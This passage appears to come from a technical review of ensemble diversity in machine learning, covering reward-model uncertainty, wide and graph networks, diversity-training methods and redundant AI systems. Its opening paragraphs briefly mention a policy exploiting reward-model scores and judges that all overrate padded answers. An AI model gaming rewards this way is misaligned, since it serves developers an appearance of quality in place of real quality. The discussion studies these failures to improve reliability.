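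*RewardUQ* (2026) is the largest comparison of designs so far. It covers separate heads on a frozen model, LoRA ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian output layer, on models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. No design was consistently best at being confident when right and unsure when wrong. The size of the underlying model and its earlier training mattered more than the design. Separate heads did much better on a model that had already been trained as a reward model than on a general one, while LoRA ensembles depended less on the starting model because they can change its features. *RewardUQ* did not test the designs within RLHF, so its rankings may not hold once a policy starts to exploit the scores.

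Policies that share a starting point can also diverge. *POETS* (2026) trains an ensemble of policies that share one language model but have separate LoRA adapters. With a suitable learning rate for the adapters, their predictions reached almost the maximum possible divergence after 5% of training, then slowly converged. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), copies of one model learned mathematics from rewards they generated themselves, and quickly came to give different answers once they trained on separate parts of the data. Under a fixed computing budget, diversity kept increasing with more copies, but accuracy improved only slightly from two copies to four and levelled off or fell slightly at eight.

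Developers can also use disagreement to choose where to collect new human or machine preferences. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a procedure that repeatedly draws answers from the current policy and trains on the prompts where an ensemble of judges disagrees most. This adapts Gleave and Irving's idea to a changing policy, and it should direct effort to errors that only some judges make. It would tend to miss answers that every judge overrates, such as those with the needless lists and overlong summaries that separate pretraining failed to prevent.

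## Very wide networks and graph networks: collapse without shared pretraining

Ensemble members trained from scratch with different seeds can still make nearly the same predictions. Researchers have reported this for very wide networks and for networks that process graphs, such as road maps and molecules. In most of these experiments, the members already disagree little on ordinary data, so the data shift is not the cause of their agreement.

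### Why large groups agree with one another

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, begins with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose there are $S$ groups of $M$ networks, all trained in the same way from different seeds. Group $i$ predicts the average

$$\bar p_i(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \theta_{i,j}),$$

where $\theta_{i,j}$ are the weights of its $j$-th network. Every group is estimating the same quantity, the average prediction over all possible seeds. As $M$ grows, the estimates converge on that quantity and the groups stop disagreeing. If single networks' predictions have variance $\sigma^2$, the group averages have variance $\sigma^2/M$.

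The networks inside the groups differ as much as ever, because mutual information splits exactly into two parts:

$$I_{\text{all networks}} = I_{\text{between groups}} + I_{\text{within groups}}.$$

Regrouping a fixed set of networks leaves the total unchanged and only moves disagreement from the first part to the second.

Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, regrouped in steps from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. Variance shows how much disagreement between groups to expect. A random division into $S$ groups leaves, on average, $(S-1)/23$ of the variance between them:

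| Groups × networks in each | 24×1 | 12×2 | 8×3 | 6×4 | 4×6 | 3×8 | 2×12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance left between groups | 100% | 48% | 30% | 22% | 13% | 9% | 4% |

As the groups grew, the mutual information between them shrank towards zero on images of house numbers, and the AUROC for telling these images from CIFAR-10 fell slowly. Kirsch considers the fall large enough to make the difference between a leading detection method and a basic one. Some of the fall may be noise, since two groups give a rougher estimate of disagreement than 24 networks do.

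The same thing happened with groups of random forests, so the effect comes from averaging and isn't specific to neural networks. It also doesn't depend on a shift in the data. Two large ensembles, each treated as a single system, should agree closely on any input, even when the networks inside them disagree.

### Wider networks on familiar and foreign images

Kirsch suggests that a single wide network might in effect average many smaller networks, because each layer adds up signals from many units. Kirsch calls this hypothesis implicit ensembling. If it is right, two wide networks would agree for the same reason that two large groups do.

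Kirsch looked for such an effect by training ensembles of ten simple networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with their two hidden layers made up to 128 times wider. The foreign images were pictures of clothing. The ratio in the table is the mutual information on clothing divided by that on digits.

| Width | Accuracy on digits | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | Ratio | AUROC |
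|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 98.0% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 5.7 | 82.4% |
| ×4 | 98.6% | 0.023 | 0.192 | 8.2 | 84.0% |
| ×32 | 98.7% | 0.011 | 0.110 | 10.0 | 84.7% |
| ×128 | 98.5% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 11.5 | 84.8% |

Widening the networks reduces disagreement on both kinds of image. Disagreement is still higher on foreign images at every width, and the increase is proportionally larger in the widest networks, which fits the slight improvement in detection. On a version of MNIST with many ambiguous digits, mutual information fell from 0.183 to 0.081 as the networks widened, while accuracy stayed at about 76–78%.

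Kirsch's experiment builds on one in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024), which varied the width of the networks and the number of training images. On MNIST, larger networks disagreed less than smaller ones. Fellaji and Pennerath had expected them to disagree more, because a network with more weights can fit the same data in more ways.

On CIFAR-10, disagreement was low in large networks trained on few images, where Fellaji and Pennerath had expected it to peak. These networks disagreed less on house numbers than on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and using their disagreement to detect house numbers was worse than guessing. The same reversal appeared in small networks trained on many images. Large networks trained on many images detected house numbers well.

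These two reversals are the only results in this group where disagreement is lower on the shifted data than on the original. Fellaji and Pennerath couldn't explain the one in small networks. Both reversals come from simple fully connected networks, which are a poor choice for photographs, so they may be weak evidence about the image classifiers people use. However, ten ResNet-18 networks also behaved oddly when data were scarce. Their disagreement on ordinary test images rose with the number of training images up to about a thousand, then began to fall.

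### Looking for the smaller networks inside

If a wide network averages many smaller ones, it should be possible to extract the smaller ones. Kirsch took one MNIST network at 64 times the original width and learned ten masks, each of which keeps only some rows and columns of every weight matrix. The training objective rewarded masks that differed from one another and still classified the training digits correctly. The ten sub-networks had nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks of the same width. But the entropy of their averaged prediction detected clothing less well than the entropy of the wide network's own prediction.

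Kirsch also split pretrained image models into ensembles without training any masks. These models normally average their features over all regions of an image before classifying it. Kirsch removed that step and treated the predictions for separate regions as ensemble members, up to 49 for the ResNets. On the re-collected ImageNet images, disagreement between regions often separated reliable answers from unreliable ones better than the original model's entropy did. Calibration was worse, though, and the advantage shrank or disappeared once temperature scaling corrected the models' confidence.

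Kirsch says these experiments fit the hypothesis but don't prove it. The masks were trained to differ, so they show that a wide network contains varied sub-networks, but not that its normal output averages them. The regions of a photograph show different things, so the model's predictions for them could differ even if it had nothing left to learn.

The MNIST figures fit the hypothesis only loosely. If a network 128 times as wide averaged 128 times as many independent sub-networks, the variance between networks would fall by a factor of 128, and mutual information by roughly as much. Mutual information fell only about fourfold on digits and twofold on clothing. Any sub-networks must therefore make strongly correlated predictions, or something else must keep the wide networks disagreeing.

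Dern and colleagues prove that the average of infinitely many of their random-feature models, whose features stay fixed, is exactly the same function as one infinitely wide model. The comparison changes for ordinary networks, which also learn their features. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, found that an ensemble of narrow networks performs worse than a single wide one, so a wide network must do something that averaging narrow ones can't reproduce.

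### Do infinitely wide networks all agree?

Kirsch also argues from the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training on one input changes a network's output on another. In the infinite-width limit, this kernel is the same for every seed and stays fixed during training. Kirsch concludes that the members of an ensemble of infinitely wide networks all reach the same function, so their disagreement vanishes.

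For standard training in that limit, this is wrong. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, give the function that an infinitely wide network reaches when trained with squared error:

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\bigl(Y - f_0(X)\bigr).$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and targets, $\Theta$ is the kernel, and $f_0$ is the random function that the network computes before training. Every member has the same kernel but a different $f_0$. At a training input, the second term cancels $f_0$ and leaves that input's target, so all members agree. At other inputs, it cancels $f_0$ only partly.

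With a single training input $x_1$, the formula becomes $f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + w\,(y_1 - f_0(x_1))$, where $w = \Theta(x,x_1)/\Theta(x_1,x_1)$. If $f_0$ has variance 1 at both inputs and correlation $c$ between them, then

$$\operatorname{Var}\bigl(f_\infty(x)\bigr) = 1 + w^2 - 2wc.$$

The variance is 0 at the training input ($w = c = 1$), 0.75 for a somewhat similar input ($w = c = 0.5$) and 1 for an unrelated one ($w = c = 0$). The infinitely wide members therefore disagree more as inputs become less like the training data, as the original intuition suggests.

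*Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) analyses networks of large but finite width. Their kernel varies a little between seeds, which adds disagreement that shrinks in proportion to one over the width, while the disagreement from $f_0$ remains. By this analysis, disagreement should fall as networks get wider and then level off. Kirsch's figures for clothing do level off, at 0.110 for both ×32 and ×128, although those networks used a different loss and may be far from the theoretical limit.

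Kirsch's conclusion is correct for other kinds of infinitely wide network. Subtracting $f_0$ from each network, as Kobayashi and colleagues did in some experiments, leaves only the part of the disagreement that shrinks. The random-feature models of Dern and colleagues start with their trainable weights at zero, so they too converge on one function. Vyas and colleagues scaled the weights and learning rates so that even very wide networks keep learning features, and the variance between seeds again fell in inverse proportion to width. On a large CIFAR-like dataset, networks only 128 channels wide gave nearly the same outputs as wider ones on individual test images. ImageNet required about 512 channels and a language task about 4,000, and the outputs of narrow networks diverged from those of wide ones as training continued. These tests used unshifted data, so they don't show whether the agreement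 lasts under shift.

Whether wide members agree therefore depends on how developers set the initial weights and learning rates, not on width alone. Keeping or adding random variation has had mixed effects on shifted data. He and colleagues show that a standard wide ensemble disagrees less than a Bayesian calculation with the same kernel would justify, and they correct this by adding a fixed random function to each member. The corrected ensembles, trained on early flights from 2008 and tested on later ones, predicted delays slightly worse than ordinary ensembles when there was little or no shift and better as the shift grew. With CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the correction made no clear difference to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Kobayashi and colleagues instead removed $f_0$, which improved detection of most foreign datasets with a large Wide ResNet but lowered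 the AUROC for one set of scenes from 88% to 79% with a smaller convolutional network.

### Graph networks

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as road sensors joined by roads. Most graph networks use message passing. In each layer, every node collects its neighbours' current representations, combines them (for example, by averaging), and uses the result to update its own. After three layers, a node's prediction depends on everything within three steps of it. Neighbouring nodes share much of that information, so their predictions tend to be similar.

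Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, trained ensembles of five such networks on eight datasets. They compared the probabilities that the ensemble and a single network assigned to the correct answers. The loss in the table is the average negative logarithm of that probability (or of the probability density, when the answer is a number), and the gain is the increase in likelihood from using the ensemble instead of a single network.

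| Dataset | Predicts | Loss, single network | Loss, ensemble | Gain in likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | classes | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0% |
| MolHIV | classes | 0.115 | 0.112 | 0.3% |
| Tolokers2 | classes | 0.371 | 0.367 | 0.4% |
| Cora | classes | 0.612 | 0.600 | 1.2% |
| QM9 (5% of the data) | numbers | 0.833 | 0.803 | 3% |
| Artnetviews | numbers | 0.993 | 0.958 | 4% |
| Chameleon | numbers | 0.868 | 0.749 | 13% |

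The gain in classification is below 1% on every dataset except Cora, compared with roughly 20% in well-known vision experiments. If two members give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, averaging raises the likelihood by 0.8%. A gain of about 20% would require probabilities as far apart as 0.9 and 0.25.

Disagreement between members contributed little even to these small gains. For the datasets with numerical answers, Vieira and colleagues combined the ensemble's average prediction with the uncertainty estimate of one randomly chosen member. On Artnetviews and QM9, this did almost as well as the full ensemble. The ensemble helped mainly by making predictions slightly more accurate.

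They also report that mutual information in classification rarely exceeded 10% of its maximum. That is weaker evidence of collapse, because image ensembles can score as low. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, the deep ensemble's mutual information on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was under 2% of the maximum. But that ensemble was right 95% of the time, while the CiteSeer ensemble was right only 71% of the time, so its members could have disagreed far more.

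The task in the eighth dataset, PEMS, is to estimate the missing traffic speeds on a road network from sensors at some of its nodes. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Method | Loss | Typical error in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess and uncertainty everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
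| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicts speeds better than the constant guess does, but it is so overconfident that it gives the true speeds only about 36% of the likelihood that the constant guess gives them. Each member is overconfident, and the members disagree too little to correct this. The comparison favours the Gaussian process, which suits signals that vary smoothly over a graph. The Bayesian network's lead over the constant guess is within the variation between runs.

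To test a shift, Vieira and colleagues trained on nodes whose neighbours are mostly not linked to one another and tested on nodes in tightly linked neighbourhoods. On Artnetviews, the share of variation the ensemble explained fell from 60% to 36%, and the ensemble's gain in likelihood stayed below 3%. On Tolokers2, the gain stayed below 1%. Errors rose, but the ensemble's advantage, already small before the shift, did not. This again looks like low diversity everywhere, though Vieira and colleagues don't report how much disagreement changed.

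The members hadn't all reached the same weights. Averaging their weights usually produced a network that performed worse than a single member, whereas copies fine-tuned from one pretrained image model can often be averaged without this loss. The graph networks seem to reach similar predictions through different weights.

### How smoothing limits disagreement

For tasks that predict something about each node, Vieira and colleagues prove that smooth predictions limit the variance between members. They measure the roughness of a set of predictions $z$ by adding up the squared differences across all edges:

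$$\mathcal{E}(z) = \sum_{\text{edges } (i,j)} (z_i - z_j)^2.$$

Suppose that every member fits the labelled nodes exactly and that the members' average roughness is at most $\rho$. Fitting the labels takes some minimum roughness, $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$, so only $\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is left for differences between members. At the labelled nodes, no member deviates from the ensemble's average. A deviation elsewhere must start from zero at those nodes and build up along the edges, which adds roughness. The total variance, summed over all nodes, therefore satisfies

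$$V \le \frac{\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is larger when the unlabelled nodes are well connected to labelled ones.

In a row of three nodes with the ends labelled 0 and 1, the smoothest prediction for the middle node is 0.5, which gives a roughness of 0.5. If a member predicts $0.5 + e$, its roughness is $0.5 + 2e^2$. So if the members' average roughness is 0.6, the variance of their predictions for the middle node can't exceed 0.05. With nine unlabelled nodes between the ends, the same 0.1 of roughness above the minimum would allow about 20 times as much total variance.

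Ordinary networks that ignore the edges have no such limit. In a demonstration on a line of 100 nodes, the members of an ensemble of these networks disagreed freely on the nodes between the labeled ones. Graph networks disagreed less, and deeper ones hardly disagreed at all. Chameleon, a dataset where linked nodes often have different answers, also fits this account, since its networks need predictions that vary more between linked nodes and its ensemble gained the most among the datasets in the first table.

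The bound on disagreement depends on the graph, the training labels and how rough the predictions are, but not on the correct answers at unlabelled nodes. If a shift changes those answers, every member can become wrong without the bound rising. The bound doesn't guarantee low disagreement, because training may produce rough predictions. It also doesn't cover MolHIV and QM9, where the networks make one prediction for a whole molecule.

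## Training the members to disagree

If an ensemble's members agree where they ought to differ, developers can try to train them to differ. They usually do this by adding a diversity penalty, a term that increases the loss when members make similar predictions on the training examples. The effect is often small. In *Amended Cross Entropy Cost* (2020), such a term raised the accuracy of five small networks on handwritten digits from 97.90% to at most 98.02%. It's also unclear whether differences learned on the training examples carry over to shifted data.

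### Differences that stop where the data stop

Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, argue that a diversity penalty on training predictions does not push members to differ where there are no data. They built two-dimensional datasets with large gaps, so that two classifiers could agree on every training point and still disagree in the gaps. Networks that differed only in their seeds were essentially identical after training. Negative correlation learning, an established diversity penalty, had no effect when weak and left one of the two members no better than guessing when strong. With careful tuning, the members learned different boundaries among the training points but still extrapolated the same way.

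Their alternative, local independence training, compares how members respond to small changes in an input. A member's gradient at an input, $\nabla f(x)$, is the direction in which its output rises fastest. Two members are locally independent if a small step along one member's gradient leaves the other's output unchanged, which happens when the gradients are at right angles. The training loss is

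$$\sum_m \mathcal{L}(f_m) + \lambda \sum_{m<l} \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\cos^2\bigl(\nabla f_m(x), \nabla f_l(x)\bigr)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose every training point has two positive coordinates or two negative ones. One member can classify points by the sign of the first coordinate and another by the sign of the second. Their gradients are at right angles, and they disagree on any point whose coordinates have opposite signs. They agree on every training point, so the extra diversity doesn't lower training accuracy.

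Ross and colleagues also split each of five small datasets by distance from the centre, trained networks on the nearer half and tested them on the farther half. Their method did best on this task but was only competitive on random splits. The networks had one hidden layer, so this is weak evidence about large models. The penalty also applies only at the training points, so it controls how the networks behave a small step away from the data but guarantees nothing further out.

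### Disagreement on unlabelled inputs

A more direct approach is to collect shifted inputs, without labels, and reward the members for disagreeing on them. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, call their version D-BAT. It trains one model normally, then trains a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on the unlabelled inputs. With two classes, the second model minimizes

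$$\mathcal{L}(f_2) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled } x}\bigl[A(x)\bigr], \qquad A(x) = -\ln\bigl(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\bigr),$$

where $p_1(0)$ is the first model's probability for class 0, and so on. The sum in brackets is the probability that the models answer differently if each draws its answer at random from its own predictions. If both give class 0 a probability of 0.9, that sum is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second model gives class 0 only 0.1, the sum is 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20.

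D-BAT is designed to counter shortcut learning, the tendency of networks to learn the simplest pattern that fits the training data. This tendency can lead every member of an ordinary ensemble to learn the same pattern. In one experiment, each handwritten digit had its own colour during training, but the test images had random colours. An ordinary network learned the colours and classified only 12.3% of the test images correctly, barely above guessing. The better of two D-BAT models classified 90.2% correctly.

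For example, suppose the training data are red 0s and green 1s, and the first model classifies by colour. The unlabelled images are green 0s and red 1s. The first model labels the green 0s "1" and the red 1s "0", so a second model that disagrees with it on both must classify by shape. Pagliardini and colleagues prove this for two features that predict the label equally well. The proof requires unlabelled images in which colour and shape predict different labels. If the unlabelled images were also red 0s and green 1s, the second model could disagree with the first only by mislabelling them.

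The unlabelled images in the coloured-digit test came from the same source as the test images. The next table shows results with unlabelled images from a different source. In the first two tasks, each image pairs a digit, the shortcut, with a picture that determines the correct answer.

| Task | Ordinary model | D-BAT, unlabelled test data | D-BAT, other unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coats or dresses, joined to digits | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
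| Cars or trucks, joined to digits | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumours at a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

D-BAT still helps when the unlabelled data come from another source, but most of the benefit disappears for cars and trucks. On photographs of household objects, it made almost no difference even with unlabelled test data (51.1% against 50.4%). These are scores for the better of the two models, chosen by validation accuracy. On the tumour slides, averaging both models gave 91.9%, slightly less than using the better one alone.

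Pagliardini and colleagues also describe a way the method can fail. If the unlabelled images are easy to distinguish from the training images, the second model can learn to recognise them and give different answers on them without learning any new feature.

### Independence instead of opposition

A model that reverses every answer of another disagrees with it completely but relies on the same feature. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, therefore reward independence. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output heads. (Unlike the heads on frozen features, these can change the features they share.) For each pair of heads, the loss includes

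$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\hat y_1, \hat y_2)\,\Vert\,p(\hat y_1)\,p(\hat y_2)\bigr),$$

where $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ are the heads' answers over the whole unlabelled set. This is also called mutual information, but here it measures how well one head's answer predicts the other's across many inputs, not how far members differ on one input. It is zero for independent answers and equally high for heads that always agree and heads that always contradict each other. Another term keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix, so that a head can't simply give every unlabelled input the same label.

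If all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and all the camels on sand, one head may learn to recognize the animal and the other the background. A labelled photograph of a cow in the desert then shows which head to keep. DivDis normally uses labels for the 16 inputs on which the heads disagree most.

Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds in which the background always matched the bird during training. They measured each model's accuracy on its worst of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two. Using the same kind of labels to pick the better member of an ordinary ensemble gave only 36.0%, so the gain comes from training the members to disagree, not from choosing between them.

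Such a pair can be very good at revealing errors. Suppose one member always classifies by the background and the other always by the bird, on photographs where bird and background are unrelated. The first member is wrong half the time and the second is never wrong, so they disagree on exactly the photographs that the first gets wrong, and their joint failure rate is zero. But an operator can't tell from the disagreement which member is right, and if both are equally confident, averaging their predictions produces a tie.

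### What the unlabelled data must contain

Both methods depend on unlabelled data that separate the competing rules. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) measured this dependence in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* by varying the share of unlabelled images on which the shortcut gives the right answer. D-BAT worked best when this share was zero, because it rewards disagreement with the first model on every image. DivDis worked best when the share was one half, where the two rules disagree on half the images, as independent rules with two classes should. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the share moved away from these values. Neither method can beat guessing when the shortcut is always right on the unlabelled images.

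An operator can't calculate that share without knowing which shortcut the first model has learned, and the share also depends on the architecture. Benoit and colleagues built two sets of unlabelled images for the same training data. With the first set, D-BAT scored 89.2% using a simple fully connected network and 56.7% using a ResNet-18. With the second, it scored 55.4% using the fully connected network and 77.0% using the ResNet-18.

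Adding members didn't make up for a poor choice of model. On the bird photographs, D-BAT with the second-best pretrained network scored 57.1% whether it trained two models or five. Even that overstates how well the method would do in practice, because the score is for the best member, chosen with perfect knowledge. Even in theory, having many members that disagree doesn't guarantee a good one. For $n$ test inputs with two classes, there are always $2n-1$ classifiers that fit the training data and do no better than chance on the test inputs, any two of which agree on at most half of those inputs. Training members to disagree makes them search a wider range of rules, but finding useful ones also depends on the architecture and pretraining.

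### Hard training examples instead of shifted data

Developers often have no sample of the shift that will come. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, instead apply D-BAT's penalty to training examples that the ensemble finds hard. If the ensemble's loss on example $n$ is $\ell_n$ and the average loss in its batch is $\bar\ell$, the penalty on that example has the weight

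$$w_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\bar\ell^{\,2}}.$$

An example with twice the batch's average loss gets more weight as that average falls during training. Its weight is 1 when its loss is 4 and the average is 2, but 4 when its loss is 1 and the average is 0.5. The penalty thus stays weak until the ensemble's mistakes are informative. To save computation, the method compares only one random pair of members per batch.

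They tested this on ImageNet with a vision transformer pretrained on a larger image collection, and trained only its last two layers. The table gives the accuracy of the averaged prediction. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that image classifiers often misclassify, and ImageNet-R consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions.

| Ensemble | Members | Ordinary | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Corrupted, severity 5 |
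|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds | 5 | 85.4% | 39.9% | 46.3% | 38.6% |
| Different training settings | 5 | 85.4% | 39.9% | 46.5% | 39.0% |
| D-BAT | 5 | 85.1% | 37.8% | 45.2% | 40.3% |
| DivDis | 5 | 85.1% | 36.3% | 41.8% | 40.2% |
| Hard examples | 5 | 85.3% | 43.0% | 48.7% | 40.7% |
| Different training settings | 50 | 85.5% | 42.5% | 48.5% | 39.0% |
| Hard examples | 50 | 83.6% | 50.6% | 53.8% | 39.3% |

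Five members trained on hard examples did about as well on the two natural shifts as 50 members with different training settings. On ImageNet-A, their averaged predictions scored 4.7 points higher than the best of the five, so averaging corrected some of the individual members' mistakes. On heavily corrupted images, averaging added only 0.3 points.

D-BAT and DivDis did worse on ImageNet-R than ensembles trained from different seeds, even though both methods used unlabelled images from ImageNet-R. This is a poor result at a realistic scale, but the test was not quite fair. Rubinstein and colleagues trained all the D-BAT members at once on frozen features, whereas the method's inventors had switched to training one model after another because simultaneous training was unstable.

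The hard-example method can also make members disagree much more on images from outside the known classes. In the version that detected such images best, five members gave an average of 1.36 different answers to ordinary photographs and 4.68 to photographs of plants from unknown classes. Detection improved less, from an AUROC of 96.9% for the confidence of an ensemble whose members had different settings to 97.7%, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 82.9%. In the version that best detected corrupted images, the five members nearly always gave five different answers, even to ordinary photographs, and the ensemble classified only 1.0% of those correctly, so it might be useful for detection but not for classification.

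### Why forced disagreement can hurt

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles with four kinds of penalty, each of which could encourage or discourage diversity. Encouraging diversity improved 73% of the 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. Discouraging diversity left 74% of large-network ensembles as good as before or better. The strongest encouragement lowered ImageNet accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%. The pattern was the same under a mild data shift, on a re-collected CIFAR-10 test set.

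This follows from the ensemble's loss, which equals the members' average loss minus their diversity. Suppose two members both give the correct class a probability of 0.99. If a penalty pushes one of them down to 0.60, diversity rises by 0.03 but the members' average loss rises by 0.25, so the ensemble's loss goes from 0.01 to 0.23. If both members instead start at 0.5 and move to 0.9 and 0.1, their average prediction stays at 0.5 and the ensemble's loss does not change.

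Large networks make many more confident, correct predictions. An ensemble of ResNet-50 networks had confidence above 0.9 on more than half of ImageNet's validation images, and classified about 95% of those correctly. Sparing these predictions from the penalty would require knowing in advance which answers are wrong. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble correctly classifies most of the images on which diversity rose. Consistent with this explanation, large networks trained to predict numbers, whose overestimates and underestimates can cancel, improved in 12 of 16 cases.

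Mixing architectures does not require making any member worse. Even so, the best of more than 1,000 ensembles combined the strongest networks, which differed least from one another. This also held on CINIC-10 and corrupted ImageNet images.

### Where the objection applies

These results are evidence against forcing members to disagree on training examples they already get right. They don't refute D-BAT or DivDis, which let the members agree on the training data. Abe and colleagues separately list methods that use extra data, and note reported gains from these. The two lines of work also measure success differently, since the penalties were meant to improve the average of all members, whereas D-BAT and DivDis are mainly meant to produce one good member for someone to select.

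The argument that disagreement makes predictions worse still partly applies to these methods, because it covers any input, labelled or not, that the members would otherwise classify correctly and confidently. When a shift breaks a shortcut, the unlabelled data contain few such inputs, so disagreement does little harm. On a mildly shifted set, where ordinary networks are still mostly right, it is likely to do considerable harm. The hard-example method is consistent with this argument, because it uses the training labels to direct disagreement towards errors. Those labels can be debatable, and *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports that whether to encourage or suppress diversity depends on how the human annotators disagree.

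Newer methods still differ in which inputs they train the members to disagree on. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) trains heads to disagree on unlabelled data and treats the inputs they disagree on as outliers. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* blurs about 30% of the training images to create shifted data, then trains heads on a frozen pretrained network to agree on the clean images and disagree on the blurred ones. This may make shifted data easier to detect, but a blurred image still has one correct label, so heads that disagree about it can't all be right.

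## What a second AI system adds when conditions change

A backup system helps only on inputs where the first system fails and the backup does not. If each system has error rate $e$ and both fail together at rate $q$, this happens on a share $e - q$ of inputs. For the invented pair of systems whose error rate rises from 5% to 40%, this share rises from 3.3% to 11.75%. The backup can correct more errors after the shift, provided someone can tell which system is right. But the share of inputs on which both fail also rises, from 1.7% to 28.25%, so an operator who needs errors to be rare is much worse off.

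Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago in aircraft, railways and nuclear reactors. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. The theory engineers developed for this depends only on when the programs fail, not on how they work, so it applies equally to AI models.

### Why separately built systems fail together

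Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs written by separate teams don't necessarily fail independently, even if the teams have no influence on one another. Early users of redundant software had hoped for independent failures.

Imagine all the systems that developers might build for a task, and let $\theta(x)$ be the share of them that fail on input $x$. This is the difficulty of the input. Its average over all inputs is the error rate $e$. Two systems picked independently both fail on input $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$, so their joint failure rate is

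$$q = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\theta^2\bigr] = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[\theta]\bigr)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta) = e^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term, $e^2$, is the rate at which both systems would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, one system's failure is a sign that the input is hard, so the other system is more likely to fail too. The correlation between the two systems' errors is $\operatorname{Var}(\theta)/\bigl(e(1-e)\bigr)$.

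Suppose that before a shift, 90% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.01 and 10% have a difficulty of 0.41. After the shift, half have a difficulty of 0.05 and half 0.75. The error rates are 5% and 40%, and the joint failure rates are

$$0.9 \times 0.01^2 + 0.1 \times 0.41^2 = 0.0169, \qquad 0.5 \times 0.05^2 + 0.5 \times 0.75^2 = 0.2825.$$

These are the invented pair's figures, so its joint failures need no explanation beyond some inputs being harder than others.

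The joint failure rate also depends on the set of systems one might have built. For copies of one pretrained model, that set contains only the possible fine-tunings of the model, which tend to succeed or fail together. McCoy and colleagues tested 100 BERT copies, and on most ordinary sentence pairs the copies were either all correct or all wrong, so difficulty was often near 0 or 1. These extreme values increase the variance of difficulty, which raises the joint failure rate.

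### The same error rate with different joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs keep coming from one fixed distribution. Their formula applies separately before and after a shift, but it can't predict how the shift will change difficulty. Shifts that raise the error rate by the same amount can have very different effects on a backup:

| Difficulty of the inputs | Each system wrong | Both of two wrong | Share of one system's errors that the other repeats | Majority of three wrong |
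|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 90% at 0.01, 10% at 0.41 | 5% | 1.7% | 34% | 3.7% |
| After: half at 0.05, half at 0.75 | 40% | 28.25% | 71% | 42.6% |
| After: 90% at 0.36, 10% at 0.76 | 40% | 17.4% | 44% | 35.1% |
| After: 2.5% at 0.01, 97.5% at 0.41 | 40% | 16.4% | 41% | 35.7% |

In the third row, the shift makes every input harder by the same amount. In the last row, previously uncommon inputs become the norm, and the two systems' failures are almost independent. Error correlation can therefore fall when the data shift. The second row is the worst for a backup because half the inputs stay easy and the other half become hard for nearly every system.

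In that row, a vote of three systems is wrong more often than one system. Most systems are wrong on the hard inputs, so voting makes a wrong answer more likely there. Eckhardt and Lee prove that a majority vote does at least as well as a single system, on average, if difficulty never exceeds 0.5. If difficulty exceeds 0.5 on some inputs, a vote of enough systems gets all of those inputs wrong. With nine systems, the error rate falls to 2.9% in the first row and rises to 47.6% in the second, where it approaches 50% as the number of systems grows.

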